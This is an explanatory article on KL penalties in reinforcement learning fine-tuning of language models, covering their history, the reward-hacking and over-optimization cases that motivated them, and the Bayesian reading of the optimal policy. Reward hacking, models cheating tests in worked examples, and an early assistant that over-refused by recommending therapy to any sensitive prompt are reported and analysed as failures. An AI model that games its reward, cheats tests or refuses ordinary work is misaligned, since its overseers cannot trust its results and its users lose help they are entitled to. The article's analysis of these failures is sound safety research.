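# KL penalties to a reference policy as an anchor on pretrained language model behavior

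## What a KL penalty is and why it might preserve humanlike behavior

A KL penalty is a term developers can add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It penalizes the model for giving its outputs probabilities that differ from those given by the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers adopted the penalty mostly because, without it, training against a reward tended to make a model's outputs repetitive or garbled. Some people who work on AI safety think it could also preserve humanlike behavior. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. If it picks up humanlike habits and values there, penalizing movement away from the earlier model might keep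 them in place.

### What a model learns from human text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the usual amount of text as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and documents. The resulting pretrained model, also called a base model, continues the text it is given. For example, it writes the rest of a recipe when given the start, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a page of exam problems.

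Predicting human text well takes a fair amount of knowledge about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe. Similarly, to predict the next post in a forum argument, it has to represent the writer's goals, temper and style. The paper calls the characters a model learns to simulate "personas" and argues that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

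Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence is behavioral. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Claude models also express distress at repeated harmful requests. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the later training that would directly reward this, so the obvious source is the human text used in pretraining.

Humanlike behavior isn't necessarily good, though. Pretraining text also contains swindlers, tyrants and many fictional machines that turn on their makers. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock plot in stories about AI takeover. Anchoring a model to human text therefore keeps it near a mixture of characters, and how reassuring that is depends on which characters the reference policy makes likely.

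### Policies and rewards

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning there is usually a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example responses, which gets the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Reinforcement learning then works from scores instead of examples. Its vocabulary comes from the study of agents that act in an environment, where a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out how the terms carry over. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. (One can also treat each token as an action. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the two views agree.)

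In each step of the training loop, the model produces responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. This repeats over a large set of prompts. If the objective has no other terms, a high-reward response becomes more likely regardless of its other properties.

Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a check that a program can run, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The difference matters for the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy in training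 can find responses that the reward model overrates. In *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to this problem.

### How KL divergence measures a change

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outputs y, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL(P, Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL(P, Q) in terms of evidence. If an observer watches behavior produced by P without knowing which of the two policies produced it, KL(P, Q) is the amount of evidence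 for P that the observer should expect to get.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and only two replies are possible, a candid one and a flattering one. The reference policy gives the candid reply 90% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model gives each reply half the time. The log ratio is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for the candid reply and ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, for the flattering one. Since the trained model gives both replies equally often, the average log ratio is 0.51 nats.

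That average is over the trained policy's outputs, which makes it the reverse KL, KL(policy, reference). Averaging over the reference's outputs gives the forward KL, KL(reference, policy), which has a different value, 0.37 nats, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty is the reverse KL. This is convenient because training already samples from the policy, but it also determines which changes incur a large penalty. The table gives the example above and two more extreme ones.

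| Reference policy (candid / flattering) | Trained policy (candid / flattering) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 99.9999% / 0.0001% | 50% / 50% | 6.21 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 50% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 nats | infinite |

In the middle row, the trained model has started giving a reply that the reference would give once in a million times, and the reverse KL is large. Safety arguments for the penalty rely on this property. Cohen and colleagues describe keeping an agent close to a familiar base policy as "an appealing and popular proposal" for avoiding catastrophic behavior. They point out that KL in this direction can be high where measures based on the plain difference between two probabilities stay small. (Most of their paper is about a weakness in the proposal, that the base policy only approximates the people it imitates.)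 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that an output with zero probability under the reference would carry an infinite penalty, so the trained policy could never produce it. Real language models give every token some probability, however small, so in practice the penalty is large but finite.

In the bottom row, the reference gave the candid reply half the time and the trained model never does, yet the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. A reply that the trained policy no longer gives drops out of the average, so the penalty comes only from the extra probability that moved to the other reply. Forward KL would be infinite for this change. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast in general terms, saying that reverse KL favors the outputs that are most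 probable under the reference, while forward KL does more to preserve the whole range of outputs the reference can produce. For anyone who hopes to preserve humanlike behavior, this means that the usual penalty is better at preventing strange new behavior than at preserving old behavior, since a habit that shows up in only some of the reference's responses can disappear with little penalty.

### The objective with the penalty

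With the penalty included, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy under training, π_ref is the reference policy, r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β is a price: it sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. At β = 0 there is no penalty at all, and at a very high β the model hardly moves.

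A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy but forbids almost none of them, so how much protection it gives depends on β and on the reward. Lambert lists a fixed β of 0.05 in one current open-source training codebase. Suppose, in the business-plan example, that a faulty reward model gives 1 to flattery and 0 to candor. With that β, moving from 10% flattery to 50% raises the average reward by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 0.51, or about 0.03. Even in the one-in-a-million case, the gain of 0.5 exceeds the penalty of 0.31. At β = 1, the penalty in that case would be 6.21, which would outweigh the gain. These comparisons depend on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

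Real responses are hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and their per-token log ratios add up over the response. A training run's KL budget is the total divergence it permits or ends up using, in nats per response.

The choice of reference model also matters. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The penalty then ties the final model to the pretrained one only indirectly, and it also protects the changes that supervised fine-tuning made.

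### What the penalty might preserve

The hope is that a KL penalty will preserve the humanlike dispositions a model gains from pretraining on human text, including a working grasp of what people value and some tendency to act accordingly. Reinforcement learning could push the model toward any behavior that scores well, including behavior that no person would think of or accept. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its earlier version, so these dispositions should survive except where changing them raises the reward enough to outweigh the penalty. One version of the idea treats human text as a rough approximation of human preferences. On this view, the reward only has to correct that approximation, and it only has to be accurate for text that resembles human text, which is easier than specifying good behavior from scratch.

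This idea is attractive because bizarre solutions to the stated objective seem to have been very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but fairly uncommon in language models. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with this impression, and its author asks whether the difference is due to scale, to training on human imitation, or to objectives that keep each change to the policy small.

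It is hard to tell whether a KL penalty preserves humanlike behavior, because other things could also keep a trained model humanlike. Marks and colleagues give two reasons that don't depend on a penalty. Post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and adapting a persona the model can already simulate may be easier than building a new kind of agent. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training, which should make models less like their pretrained base. However, they had not found their account to be a worse predictor during 2025, when post-training was scaled up heavily. Humanlike behavior in a model trained with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it. Stronger evidence would require comparing models trained with and without the penalty.

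Such a comparison also has to specify what survived, because "preserving the prior" can mean at least three things:

- **Fluent language.** The model still writes grammatical, natural text. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fluency first among the things the reference policy encodes, and here the penalty works most directly, since garbled text is improbable under the reference at nearly every token.
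- **Skills and knowledge.** The model can still translate, recall facts or solve problems it could solve before. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* is about this kind of retention. It proposes applying the penalty according to whether a response is correct, so that training can freely reshape wrong answers and the reference anchors only the right ones.
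- **Values or conduct.** The model is still honest when a lie would score better, and it still declines to cheat on a task or to harm someone. The safety hope is about this, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

Preserving one humanlike trait does not imply preserving another. A skilled con artist, for example, has excellent grammar and a good deal of knowledge but is dishonest. A reply in the LessWrong discussion argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, and that it keeps the model from producing gibberish but puts little restraint on long-term plans or preferences. According to the reply, a model could still engage in reward hacking (gaining reward in a way its designers did not intend) and justify it in "long beautiful paragraphs".

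That is an intuition rather than an experimental result, and it is somewhat too strong as stated. The KL of a whole response includes the decision to cheat, so that decision is penalized if the reference would almost never cheat. But the penalty may fall on only a few tokens. Once the response has started to cheat, the reference may also give high probability to the sentences that continue the cheating, in which case they add almost nothing to the penalty.

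A model's conduct can change seriously even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small, because KL divergence compares the probabilities of texts and does not measure values. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents also omit the penalty, so it cannot be what preserves humanlike behavior in those models.

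## From melody generators to chat assistants: how the penalty entered language model training, 2016 to 2022

The KL penalty began in control theory. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, trace it to KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control (the study of how to choose actions when their results are partly random). Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and others published the main papers between 2007 and 2012. An agent under KL control maximizes its reward but is penalized for deviating from a given policy, called the prior. In some early algorithms the prior was a technical convenience, not a way to preserve what a model had learned from people. Rawlik and coauthors used the agent's own policy from the previous round of training, which kept each update small. A related algorithm from 2015 used a uniform prior, with every action equally likely, to correct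 a tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

### A frozen copy of a melody network

In a paper first posted in 2016, Jaques and colleagues replaced the prior with a network trained on human-made data. They had trained a small recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence item by item) to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered and often got stuck on one note. To fix this, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on rules from a composition textbook. A melody earned points for staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs, and lost points for repeating a note too often. These rules are a very incomplete description of good music, so the network also had to keep what it had learned from real songs. Earlier work that combined pretraining with reinforcement learning had used the pretrained network only as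 a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what it had learned.

Their solution was to keep a frozen copy of the original network. At each step the copy supplies log p(a|s), the logarithm of the probability it gives to note a after the sequence s. Training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \mathbb{E}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi]$$

Here R is the total reward of a melody that the policy writes, and p and π are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the policy, respectively, give to the whole melody. The last two terms add up to minus the reverse KL between the policy and the frozen copy. The whole expression is therefore the usual KL-penalized objective divided by a constant, with c corresponding to β. The log p term favors notes that are likely under the frozen copy. The −log π term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for producing varied melodies.

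The training targeted excessively repeated stretches of notes, and cut their share of all notes from 63.3% in the original network's melodies to 0.03% or less in all three versions of the algorithm that Jaques and colleagues tried. They also trained a network on the music rules alone, starting from the same weights. The average log probability of its notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what a random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. Starting from a pretrained network was therefore not enough to keep what it had learned. The three versions with the prior stayed above that level over 3 million training steps, but this is a weak test because they were trained partly to maximize this log probability.

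In a more independent test with 192 online ratings of paired melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three versions to the original network. The study left out the network trained on rules alone, so it shows that adding the rules improved the music but not how much the prior contributed.

A strong reward also easily overrode the prior. Each excessively repeated note received a reward of −100, so with c set to 0.5, avoiding one could offset 200 nats of divergence. Excessive repetition was one of the original network's most pronounced tendencies, and training almost eliminated it. This was intended, but a penalty this weak relative to the reward would not have protected a desirable behavior any better.

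A second experiment, on drug design, had a less reliable reward. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favored valid, drug-like molecules that would be easy to synthesize. Jaques and colleagues found that the model could exploit this reward by writing a single "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, which scored unrealistically well on one of the measures. They added special penalties for both tricks. Even with these penalties and the frozen copy in place, the trained model favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on a standard index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already very probable under the original network. Because these molecules resembled the training data, the KL penalty did little to discourage them.

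### Chatbots that became cheerful

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to conversation. They put more than 40 chat models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and then trained new models on this fixed batch alone. Most of the reward came from how people had responded: positive sentiment, longer messages, longer conversations and laughter (the number of times "ha" appeared). The models also earned reward for asking questions.

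When the algorithm learns from a fixed batch, it must estimate the value of each possible next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Most words never occur in most contexts in the batch, so their estimated values are mostly noise. Because the algorithm looks for the highest value, it tends to pick words that it has overestimated by chance, and it can't correct these errors by trying the words out. Penalizing divergence from a pretrained language model can help by keeping the policy close to realistic sentences, which the batch is more likely to cover.

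Ninety people chatted with the resulting bots and rated them on seven-point scales. Average fluency ranged from 1.87 to 2.46 for the three methods without KL control and from 3.24 to 3.73 for the three with it. Average overall quality ranged from 1.64 to 1.87 without KL control and from 2.33 to 2.60 with it. One bot trained without KL control asked a question in every reply and padded each reply to the maximum length of 30 tokens with phrases like "where did you say to me?".

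The bots with KL control wrote realistic sentences but became more polite, supportive and cheerful, presumably because people in the batch had responded well to such language. The researchers noticed this after training and then measured it by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "happy for you". Cheerfulness is a fairly harmless trait, but this is an early case of a penalty preserving fluency while the model's character shifted toward what was rewarded. Compared with the pretrained model, the bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from people but no higher ratings for quality.

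### GPT-2 and human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took the penalty from these two papers and applied it to a much larger language model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They had two kinds of task. In one, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. People chose the best of four outputs, and their choices trained a reward model. Reinforcement learning then used a modified version of its score r:

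$$r(x, y) - \beta\left[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\right]$$

where ρ is the reference policy. For any single response the second term can be a charge or a refund, depending on whether the policy or the reference gives that response more probability. On average it equals the usual KL penalty.

The reference for the summarization tasks was GPT-2 itself. For the style tasks it was GPT-2 after some further training on books. So at this stage the penalty tied the policy to a model of ordinary human writing, with no examples of assistant behavior in between. (The researchers did lower the reference's sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so it was a somewhat less varied version of that model.)

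Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL term:

- It acts as an entropy bonus.
- It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range of text where the reward model is valid.
- In the style tasks it is part of the definition of the task. People judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the KL term for coherence and staying on topic.

They also tested training without the KL penalty, using an Amazon review classifier's score for positive sentiment as an artificial reward. The model answered different prompts with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding only an entropy bonus made the outputs more varied, but they were still nonsense, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The classifier rated both kinds of output as 99.97% likely to be positive. An entropy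 bonus rewards any kind of variety, and there are far more ways to arrange words into nonsense than into sentences. The log probability under the reference must therefore be the part of the KL term that produces natural language.

How strong to make the penalty was a practical difficulty, because training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each step:

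$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The error e is the relative difference between the KL divergence and its target, limited to 20% in either direction. If the target is 10 nats, a KL divergence of 9 nats gives an error of −0.1, and β falls by 1%. A KL divergence of 15 nats would give an error of 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. That is the most β can change in one step, so doubling it takes at least about 35 steps.

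The KL target was 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. The continuations were at most 24 tokens long, so this comes to roughly 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. If optimizing the reward pushes the KL above the target, the controller raises β until the KL is near the target again. The target therefore determines how far the policy moves from the reference, while the reward determines the direction. The summarization runs instead used a fixed β of 0.03 or 0.1.

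After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarization went less well because the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. They preferred the models' summaries even to ones written by people, but the researchers disagreed. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the labelers' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The penalty did not prevent copying, because a copied sentence is good human language and the original model already copied some of the time.

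### The sign-flip bug

The most informative run in the project was an accident. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, they write, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The result was a model that sought out whatever people had rated worst while the penalty still held it to natural language. (This makes sense if the first reversal affected the whole modified reward, including the penalty, so that the second one restored the penalty.)

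The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write only such continuations, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad" and suggest giving labelers something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

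The penalty kept the text fluent in this run, but the reward determined the content, which was the opposite of what anyone wanted. A model of human text gives explicit writing some probability because people write it. If the reference wrote such a continuation one time in a hundred, a policy that wrote nothing else would have a KL divergence from it of only about 4.6 nats, less than either of the targets above. The bug therefore shows that a penalty strong enough to preserve fluency can leave a model free to behave about as badly as its reward encourages. This was a single unplanned run with an extreme reward, so it doesn't show how a much stronger penalty would have done, or how often a realistic reward would push a model toward content that bad. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that staying close to human text is enough to preserve good values.

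### The reference becomes a fine-tuned model

OpenAI's next paper on the subject, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), changed the penalty's reference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries written by the original posters, then used this supervised model as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that starting reinforcement learning from a supervised summarizer reduced copying. The share of copied sentences fell from 71% to 6% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 30% for news.

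The new reference, a supervised summarizer, was still a model of human writing, but a much narrower one. Measuring the penalty from this model instead of GPT-2 discouraged text that would be unusual in a Reddit user's summary, even if it was common elsewhere on the web. The penalty now mainly protected the behavior that developers had just trained, and protected the pretrained model's other behavior only indirectly.

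Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They no longer rely on it for coherence, presumably because labelers were now judging the whole summary and would mark down an incoherent one. They also showed that the second reason was a real concern by training policies with different values of β and asking labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their quality fell even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

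### InstructGPT and its second anchor

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to general requests. They started from GPT-3, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and rank model outputs. They trained the new models, called InstructGPT, with a KL penalty at every token, measured from the supervised model, with β at 0.02. Their only stated purpose for the penalty is to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. Of the three reasons OpenAI gave for it in 2019, only this one remained, so keeping the model close to human text was now mainly a way to keep the reward accurate.

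The penalty did not prevent some loss of skill. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They worried that such a cost would encourage people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Their remedy was to mix some of the original pretraining into reinforcement learning, which gives the objective

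$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the familiar reward with its penalty. The second part rewards the policy for giving high probability to passages from the pretraining text, as in pretraining, and γ sets its weight. This second part is also a KL term because, apart from a constant, the average of log π(x) over human text equals minus the forward KL from that text to the policy. Unlike the usual reverse KL, it therefore protects the breadth of what the model can write. It is also computed directly from human text, so it needs no frozen model.

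Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning reduced the performance drops on all the tests, and the new model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the version without the mixing. Ouyang and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results.

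That last result matters for the idea of the penalty as an anchor, because it tests the most natural fix, tying the policy directly to the pretrained model. One likely reason for the failure is where the penalty applies. Training computes it on the policy's own responses to customers' prompts, so it has little direct effect on how the model reads a passage for a comprehension test or translates from French. The pretraining term covers a far wider range of text. (The supervised model that served as the starting point had some protection of this kind too, since 10% of its fine-tuning data was pretraining text.)

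Apart from these results on skills, InstructGPT's conduct changed in mixed ways. It gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, though this advantage disappeared without that request. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. This fits a model that had learned to do what users ask, which contractors were told to put first during training. All the reinforcement-learning versions had the penalty, so the comparison can't show what the penalty contributed, but the penalty did not prevent a large change in how the model responded to harmful requests.

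### An assistant almost without a penalty

Anthropic's first assistant of this kind used the same basic method with a far weaker penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the KL coefficient to 0.001. They write that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below 0.1 units of reward. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one only about 52.5% of the time.

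Their reference was also closer to the pretrained model than InstructGPT's was. They began with context distillation rather than a supervised stage with human demonstrations. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt always preceded its input, and they describe it as much more like simple prompting than like fine-tuning.

Despite the weak penalty, their larger models kept their skills. After training, the 13 and 52 billion parameter models did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with a few examples, while small models got considerably worse. Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models forget less when fine-tuned. They mixed in no pretraining text, so neither of InstructGPT's anchors seems to have been necessary in this case. But the comparison with InstructGPT is loose because the models, the training data and most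 of the tests differed.

The models' behavior was less stable. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to over-optimizing for harmlessness, since a refusal or a referral is an easy way to score well. They partly fixed it by training on a larger share of prompts asking for help with a task, rather than by strengthening the KL penalty, which might also have slowed the drift.

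They found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and that the reward model became less reliable at high scores. About once a week, they collected new human comparisons of responses from their latest models and retrained the reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues had also collected new labels while training their summarization models. A KL penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate, while new comparisons extend that range to the responses the policy now produces. They can make a weak penalty workable, but they don't keep the model close to its pretrained behavior.

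## The policy that KL-penalized training aims for, and its reading as Bayesian updating

For any reward, reference policy and positive β, exactly one policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective, and it has a short formula. The formula shows what the penalty would preserve if training worked perfectly. It is also the basis for a hopeful view of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training updates a model of human text rather than replacing it.

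### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted reference distribution. To see that it is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

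$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Now put this expression into the objective in place of the reward. The reference probabilities cancel, and for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can only change the last term. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted reference distribution, π*. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had stated the formula without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gave this proof.

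*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus, which gives some intuition for the exponential. At the optimum, the reward minus β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. If this quantity were higher for one response than another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective.

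### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e and e², and the products are 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.219, gives the optimal policy's probabilities. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, about 55 and about 2,981.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
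|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Average reward | | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.12 nats | 3.67 nats |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still resembles the reference, but as β falls it shifts over a narrow range to response C, which the reference gives 1% of the time. The three responses are about equally likely near β = 0.44. The policy mostly gives C at β = 0.25, and by β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

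### What holds at the optimum

A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at the optimum. This provides little safety, because language models compute their probabilities with softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so almost no response is excluded. The exponential multiplier can also make very unlikely responses common. Suppose the reference would give a response once in a billion times, and that response's reward is 1 point higher than that of every other response. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the optimum gives this response about a third of the time. At β = 0.04, the share rises to nearly 99%.

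Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy produces one correct solution nine times as often as another, equally rewarded one, so does the optimal policy. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve humanlike behavior, because training should not change aspects of behavior that don't affect the reward.

But two kinds of response can both become more frequent while the odds between them stay constant. Suppose that on some programming task the reference fails 90% of the time, solves the problem honestly 9% of the time and cheats the tests 1% of the time. If the tests give honest solutions and cheats the same reward, then at small β the optimum is honest 90% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. Cheating is ten times as common as before, though the odds of cheating rather than solving the problem honestly are still one to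 nine. On a harder task, where the reference cheats 1% of the time and solves the problem honestly 0.1% of the time, the optimum at small β would cheat about 91% of the time.

The property also requires exactly equal rewards, because a small β magnifies any difference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. On the reward scale that Bai and colleagues used with this β, a difference of 0.1 reflects only a very slight human preference. A learned reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so the property applies mainly to verifiable rewards.

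### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which multiplying a prior by a likelihood and rescaling gives a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand the penalty.

Korbak and colleagues begin with training on the reward alone. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy is to give that response every time. If several tie, any mix of them is equally good, including always giving the same one. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed. They link the collapse to the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They accept that a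 user may want only the single best translation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

With the penalty, the problem becomes one of inference. Suppose r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that response y is inoffensive, so that exp(r(y)) is the probability itself. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the reference's responses, given that they are inoffensive, is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)), rescaled. This is the optimum for β = 1. Moreover, for every policy π,

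$$\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the log probability that a random response from the reference is inoffensive, and the right side is the penalized objective. Statisticians raise a lower bound of this kind when they do variational inference, a method that approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. (The derivation needs rewards below zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the optimum.)

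Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. Reinforcement learning is one way to sample from the target. Another is to sample from the reference policy and discard unacceptable responses. Either task can fail independently, since the target may not capture what people want, or training may not produce a policy that matches the target.

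They also attribute the method's success to matching a distribution rather than maximizing reward. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while a related method that minimizes forward KL to a target, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-penalized training. This goes a bit far, because the reward still determines the target.

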